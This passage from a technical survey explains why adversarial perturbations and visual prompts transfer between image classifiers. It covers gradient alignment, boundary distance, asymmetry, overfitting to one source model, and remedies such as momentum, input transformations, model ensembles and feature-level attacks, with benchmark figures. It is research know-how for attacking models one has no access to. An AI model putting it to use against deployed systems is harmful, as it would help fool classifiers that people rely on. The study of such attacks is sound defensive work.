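The two accounts differ on what a perturbation towards "cat" contains. In the data account, it contains faint but real evidence for "cat", which any suitable network could learn to use. In the superposition account, it can consist largely of small amounts of unrelated features that happen to overlap with "cat" in the source model. Gorton and Lewis apply this second account to the relabelling experiment, suggesting that the perturbations encode interfering combinations of useful circuits. That could explain why a new network learns from them, but only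 if its features overlap in similar ways to the source model's.

The predictions also differ on the effect of adding dimensions. In the example with 10,000 noisy pixels, the network needs only one number to make its decision, so no features overlap. It is still fragile, and more dimensions wouldn't help. In the synthetic task of Stevinson and colleagues, the data contain no fragile shortcut to the label, and enough dimensions remove the adversarial examples entirely. Each mechanism can therefore cause fragility without the other. How much each contributes to transfer between real image classifiers remains unknown.

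The data account explains less about visual prompts, since a fixed border can't supply evidence for each picture's correct class. But the border can activate features that overlap with the picture's. Training would favour overlaps that help the source model, and the same features might interfere harmfully in a model that arranges them differently. That would fit the harm Zhang and colleagues observed, but it is a conjecture for prompts because the superposition experiments used only adversarial perturbations.

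Ordinary networks trained on the same photographs share both their fragile features and their arrangement of classes, so comparing them can't show which one makes perturbations transfer. An experiment would have to change one and hold the other fixed. One could train several networks with a narrow last layer on the same images, fixing the class directions in advance instead of learning them. Half the networks would get one arrangement, and the other half would get the same set of directions with the classes assigned to them differently, so that "cat" overlaps with "truck" instead of "dog", for example.

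If interference in the last layer causes transfer, attacks should transfer well within each group and poorly between the groups. If shared fragile features cause it, the grouping should make little difference. One could also repeat the relabelling experiment by training new networks with each arrangement on perturbed images from the first group. The data account predicts that networks with either arrangement would learn from these images, while the superposition account predicts that those with the first group's arrangement would learn much more.

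A five-dimensional layer for ten classes would be reasonable, since Stevinson and colleagues reached 87.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a layer of that width and found substantial interference in it. The test should check that both groups classify clean images equally well, because an unnatural arrangement might change what the earlier layers learn. Even if perturbations transferred equally well within and between the groups, we still wouldn't know whether features interfere in those earlier layers, where nobody can yet set the arrangement directly.

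## How do gradients and decision boundaries determine how much harm transfers?

Shared features and shared arrangements of features both influence the networks' input gradients, which are easier to measure. If two networks' gradients at a given image point in similar directions, a small change to the image that raises one network's loss also raises the other's. For small perturbations, these two gradients are enough to estimate how much harm transfers.

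### A step along another network's gradient

Let g_s and g_t be the gradients of the source and target models' losses at the same image. A small perturbation d changes the target's loss by about d · g_t. If d may have any direction but only a Euclidean length of e, the best attack on the source model is a step straight along its gradient, d = e g_s / ‖g_s‖. The target's loss then rises by about

e (g_s · g_t) / ‖g_s‖ = e ‖g_t‖ cos θ,

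where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derived this result and call cos θ the gradient alignment. A direct attack on the target would raise its loss by e ‖g_t‖, so the alignment is the fraction of a direct attack's effect that survives the transfer.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the source gradient is (3, 4) and e = 0.1. The gradient has length 5, so the attack adds 0.1 × (3, 4)/5 = (0.06, 0.08) to the image.

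| Target's gradient | Alignment | Rise in loss, transferred attack | Rise in loss, direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 0.96 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| (8, 6) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (−3, −4) | −1 | −0.50 | 0.50 |

The second target's gradient is as well aligned as the first's but twice as long, so the attack does twice the harm. In the last row, the attack lowers the target's loss.

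Training a visual prompt takes steps down the source's gradient instead of up, which reverses all the signs. A small step helps the first two targets, does not affect the third and harms the fourth. To first order, a step that helps the source model can harm a target only if their gradients point more than 90 degrees apart.

Attacks that limit the change to each pixel separately need a different measure of alignment. In the example, the fast gradient sign method raises both pixels by 0.1. This increases the loss of the target with gradient (4, −3) by 0.1, even though the cosine between the two models' gradients is 0. A direct attack under the same limit would increase the loss by 0.7, so the transferred attack has a seventh of the direct attack's effect.

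### Small alignments in high dimensions

Two random directions in n dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√n (BenShmuel, 2022, *Early Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks*, appendix). For a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, n is 150,528 and the typical cosine is about 0.0026, which is why random noise does much less harm than a gradient step of the same length. Even at n = 3,072, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the smallest angle among 100,000 random pairs was 85.3 degrees.

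An alignment of 0.05 means the directions are nearly perpendicular, at 87 degrees, but it is still 19 times the typical value for random directions. If the loss is close to linear, a transferred attack with this alignment must be 20 times as long as a direct one to do the same harm.

In ImageNet experiments by Liu and colleagues, perturbations of about 1.4 on the 0–255 scale were enough to fool the source model completely, while perturbations about 16 times larger, at about 23, fooled most of the other networks most of the time. If all the networks were nearly linear and equally easy to attack directly, a gradient alignment of about 0.06 would explain this ratio. Both conditions are doubtful, but this rough calculation shows that transfer between networks doesn't require their gradients to look similar.

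### Gradient size, alignment and variability

Demontis and colleagues define three quantities that should predict transfer. The length of the target's gradient and the gradient alignment come directly from the formula. The third is the variability of the source's loss, which is the variance of the loss at a given attack point when the source model is trained repeatedly on different samples of the same kind of data.

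The first-order result doesn't include variability. The argument for considering it is that real attacks take many steps and end at a local peak of the source's loss. If retraining the source would move that peak, the peak is probably an accident of the training sample, and there is little reason to expect the target's loss to peak in the same place.

Demontis and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish handwritten eights from nines. They used 5,900 images to train the target models, another 5,900 to train the source models and 1,000 for testing, and repeated the experiment on ten splits of the data. The classifiers included support vector machines, logistic and ridge regression, random forests and small neural networks. Each type had a high-complexity and a low-complexity version, with complexity controlled mostly by how strongly training penalised large weights. The researchers also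 studied Android malware detection and face recognition.

The simpler version of each type of classifier had smaller input gradients and made fewer errors when attacked directly. Attacks transferred better when the source's gradients were more closely aligned with the target's, and when the source's loss varied less between training samples. Simpler models usually had less variable loss and so made better sources.

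Gradient length is the hardest of the three to interpret, and Demontis and colleagues warn against comparing it across different types of classifier. For example, if a two-class network gives the correct label a probability of 99%, a copy with all its output scores doubled gives that label 99.99%, and the gradient of the copy's loss is about 50 times shorter. The copy gives every image the same label as the original, so its decision boundary (the set of inputs where its answer switches) is in the same place and it is exactly as easy to fool, even though its shorter gradient makes it look much safer.

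Measuring the distance to the decision boundary avoids this problem. Suppose the target's boundary is nearly flat and lies at distance a from the image. A step at angle θ to the shortest route reaches the boundary after about a / cos θ. If the alignment, cos θ, is 0.25, the attack must therefore be about four times as long as the shortest one.

### How close the boundaries are

A long perturbation can succeed in many directions. If an attack needs only a fraction α of the effect of a step of the same length along the gradient, its direction needs a cosine of at least α with the gradient. The squared cosines between the gradient and any set of mutually perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² of those directions can meet this condition. If the perturbation is five times the length needed along the gradient, α is 1/5 and up to 25 mutually perpendicular directions can work.

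Tramèr and colleagues used this result to estimate how many attack directions two networks share. For two fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, they found an average of 44 perpendicular directions in which perturbations of length 5 fooled the source model, and 25 of these also fooled the target. Random mixtures of these directions fooled the source in 99% of cases and the target in 89%. For two convolutional networks, they found only 15 directions on the source, of which just over two transferred. The often-quoted figure of about 25 shared dimensions therefore describes one pair of simple networks. It also depends on the permitted perturbation length, and 5 is large for these images, at about 0.18 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 1.

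They also measured the distance to each model's decision boundary directly, by moving from a test image in a fixed direction until the model changed its answer. They tried directions towards an adversarial example, the nearest image of another class, and a random input. In most cases, two models' boundaries were closer to each other than either was to the image, even in directions unrelated to an attack.

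For one pair of neural networks, the source model's decision boundary was on average 1.64 from the input in the adversarial direction, and the gap between the two models' boundaries was 0.32. A perturbation about 20% longer than needed to fool the source would therefore typically fool both. When the target had been trained with an early form of adversarial training, the gap grew to 0.63, but a perturbation of length 5 was still easily long enough to cross both boundaries.

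The decision boundaries of different ImageNet networks appear to be much further apart, relative to their distance from the image, than those of digit classifiers. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, perturbations that only just fooled the source model rarely fooled the others. Digit classifiers may agree so closely because the task is nearly linear.

On digits, an attacker may not even need a source model. Tramèr and colleagues computed the average image of a three and the average image of a seven, and shifted each test image by a length of 4 along the difference, towards the other class. These are the accuracies in percent:

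| Model | Clean images | Shifted images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2 | 39 |
| Quadratic | 99.3 | 51 |
| Fully connected network | 99.3 | 43 |
| Convolutional network | 99.9 | 76 |

Under their theorem, such a shift must work if the model meets two conditions. The last layer has to separate the classes roughly along the line between their average feature vectors, and the earlier layers have to turn the shift in pixels into a shift along that line. The first three models met both conditions. The convolutional network failed the second and was the hardest to fool.

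Gradients also explain why attacks did not transfer between the linear and quadratic models trained on digits with an exclusive-or artefact. The artefact is a pair of pixels whose product is positive for every seven and negative for every three. Neither pixel alone helps identify the digit, so the linear model gives both almost no weight, while the quadratic model can use their product. A perturbation that reverses the sign of the product fools the quadratic model but not the linear one. The two models' gradients involve different pixels, so they are nearly perpendicular. Without the artefact, attacks transferred between the two types of model more than 60% of the time.

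### Why transfer is asymmetric

The angle between two models' gradients is the same whichever model is the source. But *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) found that attack success often differs greatly when the source and target are swapped. The experiments used six ImageNet networks and 5,000 photographs that all six classified correctly. The table gives success rates in percent for some pairs of networks under a five-step attack that could change each pixel value by up to 15 out of 255.

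| First network | Second network | Made on first, tested on second | Made on second, tested on first |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | VGG-13 | 58.7 | 15.9 |
| ResNet-101 | VGG-13 | 41.6 | 10.8 |
| ResNet-18 | VGG-13 | 58.0 | 26.8 |
| ResNet-101 | ResNet-18 | 57.2 | 43.4 |
| DenseNet-161 | DenseNet-121 | 78.5 | 73.6 |
| VGG-16 | VGG-13 | 91.1 | 90.7 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that similar decision boundaries can't be the whole explanation, because similarity is symmetric and transfer isn't. The first-order result still allows asymmetry, because the harm also depends on the target model. Suppose an image is at distance 1 from model A's boundary and distance 4 from model B's, and the alignment between their gradients is 0.25. An attack made on B needs a length of 4 to fool A, but an attack made on A needs a length of 16 to fool B. If the length is limited to 10, attacks transfer from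 B to A but not from A to B.

If asymmetry comes from properties of the individual models, it should rank them consistently, and it does. The order is VGG-13, VGG-16, ResNet-18, ResNet-101, DenseNet-121, DenseNet-161. In all 15 pairs, the five-step attack succeeds more often from the later network to the earlier one than in the reverse direction. The ranking alone can't show whether a network comes early because it is easy to fool or because attacks crafted on it transfer poorly.

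A comparison with the one-step attack suggests that poor attacks are part of the reason. If the losses were linear, the gradient would be the same everywhere and extra steps would make no difference. When the source was a ResNet or a DenseNet, the five-step attack transferred better than the one-step attack to every other network, but when the source was a VGG network, it transferred worse to all the ResNets and DenseNets. From VGG-13 to ResNet-18, success fell from 35.5% with one step to 26.8% with five. The later steps on a VGG network evidently follow details of its loss that the other designs don't share. Wu and colleagues likewise report that attacks transfer less well when the source's loss is locally rough.

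Experiments with networks of different depths suggest that transfer also depends on the source model. On handwritten digits, one-step attacks made on a model with no hidden layers fooled a network with eight hidden layers 64% of the time, while attacks in the reverse direction succeeded 31% of the time. The target's fragility alone could explain this gap only if the deeper network were more fragile, but Wu and colleagues cite earlier findings that larger networks are harder to fool.

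### Bounds that combine alignment with smoothness

Gradient alignment at one image is a poor guide to transfer if the gradients change direction when the image changes slightly. For example, two decision boundaries could be shaped like staircases with tiny steps, both climbing along the same diagonal. If one runs horizontally wherever the other runs vertically, gradients at neighbouring points on the two boundaries are perpendicular. Yet the boundaries are never more than one step apart, so almost any attack that crosses one also crosses the other.

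*TRS* (2021) therefore combines alignment with smoothness. A model is β-smooth if moving the input by a distance r never changes its loss gradient by more than βr. The first-order estimate for a perturbation of length e is wrong by at most βe²/2. In the two-pixel example, where the attack raised the first target's loss by 0.48, the error is at most 0.05 for β = 10 but could be as large as 0.5 for β = 100.

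The paper proves an upper and a lower bound on the probability that a targeted attack transfers, meaning that both models classify the clean image correctly and both give the perturbed one the attacker's label. The upper bound is

P ≤ (ξ_s + ξ_t) / (ℓ_min − eB(1 + √((1 + S_max)/2)) − βe²).

Here ξ_s and ξ_t are the two models' average losses on clean images, ℓ_min is the smallest loss that either model assigns to the attacker's label on any image, and B is an upper limit on the length of both models' gradients. S_max is the highest alignment for any image and label. The bound applies only if the denominator is positive. The square root is the cosine of half the angle between the gradients, and it appears because every direction is at least half that angle away from at least one of them.

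Greater smoothness and lower alignment both reduce the bound, but alignment has a modest effect. A model is perfectly aligned with itself, so setting S_max to 1 gives the bound for direct attacks. The factor multiplying eB is then 2, compared with 1.71 for perpendicular gradients. Suppose ℓ_min is 4, the average losses are almost zero and the curvature term βe² is negligible. The theorem then rules out nearly all successful direct attacks when eB is below 2, and nearly all transfer between models with perpendicular gradients when eB is below 2.34. Perpendicular gradients therefore extend the guarantee to perturbations only 17% larger than those it covers for direct attacks.

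For an attack that always works on the source, the lower bound is

P ≥ 1 − (η_s + η_t) − (e + c_s)/(e + c_t) − (e/(e + c_t)) √(2 − 2S_min),

where η_s and η_t are the models' error rates on clean images, c_s and c_t depend on each model's losses, gradient lengths and smoothness, and S_min is the lowest alignment for any image and label. *TRS* treats c_t as small. In that case, the bound is negative whenever S_min is 0 or less, and a probability is never negative anyway. For two real networks, a right angle between the gradients at some image is almost certain, so the theorem guarantees no transfer between them.

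The bounds are more useful for showing which quantities matter than for predicting success rates. One of the paper's experiments supports the point about smoothness. A group of digit classifiers trained only to have perpendicular gradients fell to 0.0% accuracy under a direct 50-step attack on the whole group, while a group also trained to be smooth had 93.0% accuracy. Part of that difference may be unrelated to transfer, because training for smoothness penalises large gradients and so makes each classifier harder to attack on its own.

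### Perturbations that leave the surface of natural images

The theory so far takes the alignment as given. Chen and Liu (2023), in *A Theory of Transfer-Based Black-Box Attacks*, propose a geometric reason why different models should have weaknesses in the same directions. They assume that natural images lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible pixel values. A classifier learns both the shape of this surface and which parts of it belong to each class.

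They write a two-class model as a product, f(x) = b(x) · φ(x), whose sign gives the label. The first factor depends on whether x is closer to the region the model has learned for one class or for the other. The second depends only on the distance h between x and the surface:

φ(x) = (r − h) / (r + h).

On the surface, φ is 1 and doesn't change the score. At a distance greater than r, φ is negative and reverses the label. With r = 1, a cat with b = 0.8 has a score of 0.8 on the surface but −0.27 at a distance of 2, where the model classifies it as a dog.

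If two models share the same φ, a perturbation that takes the image far enough off the surface to reverse one model's classification also reverses the other's, even when the source model is inaccurate. For example, if the source misclassifies a cat as a dog, the perturbation that changes the target's output from "cat" to "dog" also changes the source's from "dog" to "cat". The theorem requires the image to lie in one of the regions the source has learned, but it need not be the correct one. Papernot and colleagues had already found this kind of transfer with an inaccurate substitute.

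Whether such perturbations exist depends on how tightly the surface curves. If it is folded into parallel sheets a distance of 1 apart, an image between two sheets is never more than 0.5 from the nearest one. Chen and Liu define Δ so that every point within a distance Δ of the surface has a unique nearest point on it. Δ is small if the surface bends sharply or nearly touches itself. Chen and Liu prove that every natural image has an off-surface adversarial example if r is smaller than both Δ and the permitted length of the perturbation. When r is larger than Δ, such examples may or may not exist.

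The theory assumes much of what it is meant to explain. Its models reverse their answers away from the surface because φ is defined to become negative there, and the main theorem gives the source and the target the same φ. Chen and Liu prove that adversarial examples do not transfer under another choice of the second factor. When ordinary neural networks approximate the product, the theorem guarantees only that the target becomes less confident. Their one experiment trained a small network on two clusters of points in a plane within three-dimensional space. It confirmed that the network's score falls as a point moves away from the plane, which is a weaker property than the score reversing. It did not test whether attacks transfer.

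### Alignment after a single training step

BenShmuel found that networks' gradients can align before the networks become accurate, which is unexpected if gradients align because networks learn the same things about the data. He gave two fully connected networks different random weights and trained them to distinguish cats from dogs in CIFAR-10, each on its own sequence of image batches. Before training, the networks' adversarial directions for the same image were about 90 degrees apart. After one step on 128 images, the average angle was below 40 degrees. Both networks were still at chance accuracy (50%). One began to improve at the third step and the other at the tenth.

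Before averaging, BenShmuel replaced every angle above 90 degrees with 180 degrees minus that angle, so two exactly opposite directions count as perfectly aligned. The average therefore shows that the two networks became sensitive along the same line, but not that an attack on one would harm the other, because on some images the attack might lower the other network's loss.

BenShmuel attributes the early alignment to the way training changes the first layer. In a single step of ordinary gradient descent, the changes to different neurons' weights were on average 72 to 76 degrees apart, both within one network and between the two. Random directions would be about 89 degrees apart. If the step is large, these changes outweigh the random starting weights, and the adversarial direction then follows them. The changes are probably similar because each is a weighted sum of the images in the batch.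 Photographs share features such as overall brightness, so even sums over different photographs can point in similar directions.

Training settings can therefore influence alignment. BenShmuel trained pairs of convolutional networks on aeroplanes and cars at two learning rates, which control the size of each training step. The pairs reached about the same accuracy but differed greatly in the final angle between their adversarial directions. He suggests that large early steps had a lasting effect, although the learning rate also affects the rest of training. All his experiments use two classes. He reports that the effect is strongest when the two networks have similar settings, so studies that train the source and target models with the same recipe may find more transfer than an attacker would achieve against a model trained by someone else.

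### Where the linear picture fails

A perturbation can fail to transfer even when the source model is exactly linear between the clean image and the perturbed one. Many networks consist of a large number of linear pieces, and Tramèr and colleagues searched for adversarial examples within the piece that contains the clean image. They found one for 93% of images, but only 17% of these transferred, compared with 95% for an ordinary step along the gradient. The search stops as soon as the source model's prediction changes, so its perturbations are probably too short to cover the gap between the source's decision boundary and the target's.

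The target model's gradients can also understate its vulnerability. Some defences flatten a model's loss around natural images but barely move its decision boundary. The first-order estimate of harm is then small, and a direct attack that follows the gradient may fail. But an attack made on an undefended source model can succeed, because that model's gradient still points towards the boundary the two models share. Tramèr and colleagues give this as the reason some early defences stopped direct attacks but not transferred ones.

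A visual prompt is much too large for a linear estimate around the clean image. But the border develops in many small steps, and the first-order result applies to each of them. If every step has length e and goes down the source's gradient, the target's average loss changes over the whole of training by about

−Σ e ‖g_t‖ cos θ,

with both gradients taken at the current border, over the border's pixels only, and averaged over the training images. Training helps the target as long as the alignment stays mostly positive along the way.

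This also explains how a pattern with no meaning for the target can still harm it. Suppose the target is already nearly as good as it can be with the starting border, and its loss rises by s²/2 when the border moves a distance s in the direction that lowers the source's loss. At s = 0, the target's gradient in that direction is zero, and the first 0.1 of movement adds only 0.005 to its loss. As s increases, the target's gradient grows and points away from the starting border, while the source's gradient still points back towards it. The two gradients are now negatively aligned, and moving from s = 0.9 to s = 1 adds 0.095 to the target's loss.

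Zhang and colleagues' borders could be tested for this by saving the border at intervals while training it on MiniGPT-4 and measuring BLIVA's loss with each saved version. If BLIVA's loss is high from the start and then stays level or falls, the frame and the shrunken picture cause the harm. If it starts low and climbs as MiniGPT-4 improves, the optimisation causes the harm, and the gradient alignment at each step would show when changes that help MiniGPT-4 begin to hurt BLIVA.

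## Why do perturbations overfit the model they were trained on, and what reduces it?

An optimiser uses anything that raises the source model's loss, including weaknesses that no other model has. In the same way, a network trained on too few examples can fit their accidental details and then do badly on new ones. In this analogy, the perturbation's pixel values correspond to the network's weights, the source models to the training examples, and the target models to the test examples. *Understanding Model Ensemble in Transferable Adversarial Attack* (Yao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) traces the analogy to a 2018 paper by Dong and colleagues. Many researchers have since used it to design attacks.

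Most attacks are trained on a single source model, so their training set of models contains one example. A visual prompt is trained on thousands of pictures but usually on only one model, so it can generalise well to new pictures but badly to new models.

An invented example shows how fitting a perturbation to one model can weaken its effect on others. Suppose a perturbation of length 1 can move in one direction that affects all models and in other directions that each affect only one model, all at right angles. Moving a distance a in the shared direction and bᵢ in model i's private direction raises that model's loss by a + 2bᵢ. The best attack on one model puts most of its length into that model's private direction, because the loss rises twice as fast there. This raises that model's loss by 2.24 but an unseen model's by only 0.45. A perturbation entirely in the shared direction would raise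 both by 1.

If the optimiser maximises the average loss of N source models, each private direction counts for only 1/N of the average. The best attack then has a = 1/√(1 + 4/N).

| Source models | Average rise in their loss | Rise in an unseen model's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.24 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
| 16 | 1.12 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 1.02 | 0.98 |

Training a perturbation on more models makes it less effective against each of them but more effective against new ones, just as a larger training set usually raises a network's training error and lowers its test error.

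### More steps can mean less transfer

The clearest symptom of overfitting is that further optimisation makes a perturbation more effective on the source model but less effective on others. The benchmark by Wang and colleagues shows this for attacks made on ResNet-50. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified, and its last row is a recalculation.

| Network | One step | Ten steps | Ten steps with momentum |
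|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (source) | 49.2 | 99.6 | 99.9 |
| VGG-16 | 54.6 | 36.5 | 57.9 |
| MobileNet-v2 | 48.2 | 33.6 | 53.4 |
| Inception-v3 | 32.8 | 17.7 | 37.4 |
| ViT | 11.9 | 7.5 | 14.5 |
| PiT | 14.1 | 11.7 | 22.5 |
| Visformer | 18.7 | 14.4 | 26.2 |
| Swin | 19.4 | 15.7 | 28.1 |
| Mean, seven unseen networks | 28.5 | 19.6 | 34.3 |

Going from one step to ten doubled success on ResNet-50 but lowered it on all seven unseen networks (three convolutional networks and four vision transformers).

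The one-step and ten-step perturbations also differ in size. The single step changes every pixel value by the full limit, but over ten smaller steps a pixel reaches the limit only if its gradient keeps the same sign throughout. If the signs were random, a typical pixel would change by about a third of the limit. Some of the fall in transfer may therefore occur because the ten-step perturbations are smaller. One could check this by increasing every pixel's final change to the full limit, keeping its sign, and testing again.

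In Wu and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, each step was a third of the limit on how much a pixel could change, so a pixel could reach the limit in three steps. Perturbations made on VGG networks still fooled ResNets and DenseNets less often as the number of steps increased, so the size of the perturbation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

Extra steps helped most between closely related models. The success rate rose from 38.5% to 73.6% from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-161, and from 58.8% to 90.7% from VGG-13 to VGG-16. This fits the analogy, since fitting the training examples more closely does little harm if the test examples are nearly the same.

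Yao and colleagues did not find this symptom in their experiments either. They attacked groups of small networks trained on digits, clothing and CIFAR-10, then tested the perturbations on a ResNet-18. Success kept rising over 20 steps. But they used momentum and several source models, both of which are supposed to prevent overfitting.

### Averaging over steps and nearby points

The momentum method keeps a running total g of past gradients and steps in the direction of the total:

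gₜ₊₁ = μgₜ + ∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y) / ‖∇ₓL(f(xₜ), y)‖₁,

xₜ₊₁ = clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁)).

Dividing by the sum of the gradient's absolute values, ‖·‖₁, gives every step a similar weight, and μ sets how slowly old gradients fade. Suppose one pixel's scaled gradients over four steps are 2, −1, 2 and −1. The plain attack moves the pixel up, down, up and down, so it ends where it started. With μ = 1, the running totals are 2, 1, 3 and 2, so the pixel moves up four times.

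Momentum makes the attack less sensitive to local bumps in the source model's loss, but it also makes the perturbation larger. In the benchmark, it raised the mean success rate on the seven unseen networks from 19.6% to 34.3%. More than half of that gain only recovers the success the attack lost by going from one step to ten.

Averaging can also remove a bump within a single step. Wu and colleagues replaced the gradient at the current image with the average gradient over noisy copies of that image. In the benchmark, variance tuning, a later method of this type, reached a mean of 54.6% when combined with momentum.

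### Varying the picture

Instead of adding noise, one can resize the picture at random and pad it back to its original size. The attack then maximises an average over K random changes t₁, …, t_K:

(1/K) Σₖ L(f(tₖ(x + d)), y).

Applying a change t to the input of a network f is equivalent to using a slightly different network, f(t(·)), so random changes provide stand-ins for additional source models without any extra training. In the benchmark, random resizing and padding raised the momentum attack's mean success on unseen networks from 34.3% to 50.9%, while success on ResNet-50 fell from 99.9% to 98.7%. One would expect this pattern from a regulariser, which prevents overfitting by making the training examples harder to fit.

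Averaging over small shifts of the picture works much less well than some other changes. It gave a mean of 31.1%, slightly worse than momentum alone. Shifts may add too little variety, because convolutional networks respond to a shifted picture in nearly the same way. The method also approximates the average by blurring the gradient, which could remove some useful detail.

*Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov et al., 2026) combines random resizing and cropping with a limit on the kinds of pattern a perturbation can contain. It encodes the image with the autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and optimises the compact code instead of the pixels. Small changes to the code mostly produce smooth changes in the picture, so the optimiser is less able to build the fine textures that suit one network. In the learning analogy, limiting the patterns corresponds to choosing a simpler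 kind of model.

With ResNet-50 as the source, Shaar and colleagues' attack succeeded against ViT on 71.3% of images, compared with 49.5% for the best competing method they ran. Some of this advantage could come from larger perturbations, because the two methods limit perturbation size differently. Shaar and colleagues only penalise changes above 16/255, and their published algorithm has no final step that removes them.

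### Averaging over source models

The most direct remedy is to train the perturbation on several real source models. One can average their losses, or average their predicted probabilities and compute the loss from that average, as Liu and colleagues did when they introduced ensemble attacks.

The choice affects which model the optimiser prioritises. Suppose one source model gives the correct label a probability of 0.0001 and another gives it 0.9. Lowering the first probability to 0.00001 raises the average of the two losses by 1.15, while lowering the second to 0.5 raises it by only 0.29. The optimiser can therefore keep lowering the probability for a model that already misclassifies the image. With averaged probabilities, the same two changes raise the loss by 0.0001 and 0.59, so the optimiser prioritises the model that still classifies the image correctly.

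The benchmark includes an attack optimised on an ensemble of ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3. Its mean success rate on the four transformers, which were not used in the optimisation, was 54.4%, compared with 22.8% for the momentum attack optimised on ResNet-50 alone.

The variety of the source models appears to matter as well as their number. Ghost Networks, which produces many imitation models by randomly disabling parts of a network, reached 29.3% on PiT, against 52.6% for the plain ensemble. Wang and colleagues attribute such weak results to the limited diversity of the imitations.

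They also conclude that equal weighting is suboptimal, and say that four methods that adjust the weights or gradients of the source models improve on it. Their figures don't support this. On the transformers, the four methods average 54.2%, 54.1%, 39.7% and 55.3%, so three roughly match the plain ensemble's 54.4% and one is much worse. The best ensemble method, More Bayesian Attack, reaches 71.0% by instead sampling many variants of a source model's weights.

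### Attacking features instead of labels

Networks with different readouts may still compute similar features in their middle layers. An attack on those features could therefore depend less on the source model's particular readout. Zhou and colleagues' Transferable Adversarial Perturbations (2018), as Wang and colleagues describe the method, adds two terms to the usual loss. In simplified form, it maximises

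L(f(x + d), y) + λ Σₗ ‖φₗ(x + d) − φₗ(x)‖² + a reward for smoothness,

where φₗ(x) is the feature vector at layer l. The middle term has the opposite effect to Feature Consistency Alignment, which reduces feature change so that a visual prompt will do less harm.

A large feature change does not help the attack if it has no effect on later layers. Feature-importance methods therefore give each feature a weight w and minimise w · φ(x + d) at one middle layer. The weight is the average gradient of the network's output with respect to that feature, taken over copies of the picture with random parts masked. Averaging tends to shrink the weights of features that matter for only one version of the picture. The features that keep large weights should describe the object itself, which other networks also have to recognise.

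Shaar and colleagues ran several recent methods that act on features, using three different source models. These are mean success rates in percent, recalculated over the eight networks other than the source:

| Method | ResNet-50 as source | ResNet-152 as source | VGG-16 as source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel2Feature | 81.3 | 89.4 | 63.5 |
| Blackbox Feature-driven Attack | 82.2 | 87.9 | 76.2 |
| Intermediate-Level Perturbation Decay | 71.5 | 76.2 | 76.7 |
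| Multi-Feature Attention Attack | 63.4 | 69.2 | 61.1 |

Pixel2Feature ranks first when the source model is ResNet-152 but third of four when it is VGG-16. How well a method that picks out the source model's important features performs evidently depends on which features that model has. Many comparisons use only one source model, so their rankings could be misleading.

ResNet-152 was a better source than ResNet-50 for all four methods, which counts against Wu and colleagues' rule that smaller models make better sources. In their tests against VGG-19, the most successful source models had both a low error rate and few parameters. However, Wu and colleagues used older attacks whose only protection against overfitting was a limited number of steps.

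### Mixing in other pictures

Clean Feature Mixup replaces the perturbed picture's features at several layers with a blend:

(1 − η) φ(x + d) + η φ(x′),

where x′ is an unrelated clean picture and η is a random mixing weight. The perturbation has to produce the chosen label even though features of other objects are competing with it. A pattern that relies on a delicate balance among the source's features should fail this test, whereas a strong pattern that many networks recognise should survive.

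Wang and colleagues tested Clean Feature Mixup on targeted attacks. With ResNet-50 as the source, it produced the chosen label on an average of 47.6% of images across the seven unseen networks, compared with 14.6% for a method that directly maximises the chosen label's score. Another method, Self-Universality, clearly overfit the source, succeeding on every image on ResNet-50 but on only 5.4% on the unseen networks.

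Learn to Transform, which searches for good combinations of image changes during the attack, had the highest rate, producing the chosen label on 77.6% of images on average. It was designed for untargeted attacks, but the best input-changing method designed for targeted attacks reached only 54.0%. Learn to Transform is therefore an exception to Wang and colleagues' conclusion that methods designed for targeted attacks generally do better.

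These rates are far above the 0% to 4% that Liu and colleagues found in 2016 using single source models. A targeted perturbation can therefore produce its chosen label across a wide range of ordinary networks if the optimiser is kept from exploiting the source model's peculiarities. Against an adversarially trained network, Learn to Transform and Clean Feature Mixup each produced the chosen label only 0.2% of the time.

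### Stopping the source model's training early

All the remedies so far change the attack, but one can also change the source model. A fully trained model is a poor choice. Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, saved a ResNet-50 after every pass through the training data and made perturbations on each saved version. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, transfer peaked about one or two thirds of the way through training and then usually declined.

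Earlier researchers had explained this with the robust and non-robust features described by Ilyas and colleagues. They proposed that a network first learns robust features, which transfer better because they are more stable, and learns non-robust ones later. If so, perturbations from a source model trained only on non-robust features should transfer better as training continues, because the model has nothing else to learn.

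Gubri and colleagues tested whether a shift from robust to fragile features explains why transfer rises and then falls as the source model trains. They trained one source model on each of the robust and non-robust data sets that Ilyas and colleagues had constructed, and transfer from both models rose and fell at about the same times. They also used an ordinary source model to attack networks that had learned from either robust or fragile features, and the same stage of the source model's training worked best against all of them. A shift in features can't easily explain either result.

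They found that the learning rate was a better predictor of when transfer peaks. Their standard schedule for CIFAR-10 divides it by ten after 50 and after 100 passes, and transfer to each of the ten target networks peaked between passes 51 and 55. When they moved the cut to pass 25, 75, 100 or 125, the peak moved with it, although it was smaller at 25. With a constant learning rate, there was no peak. So the amount of training alone doesn't determine when transfer is best.

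### Flat regions of the loss

Right after each cut in the learning rate, the sharpness of the training loss also fell abruptly. Sharpness describes how much the loss can rise when the network's weights w change slightly:

max over ‖v‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + v) − L(w).

A network is in a flat region if its loss stays low when its weights change slightly, and in a sharp region if the loss rises a lot. Gubri and colleagues suggest that continued training moves the network into sharp regions with lower loss, where its features become too specific to be useful for attacking other networks.

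To test this, they trained source models with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). At each training step, SAM moves the weights a distance ρ uphill, computes the gradient there, and applies it to the original weights:

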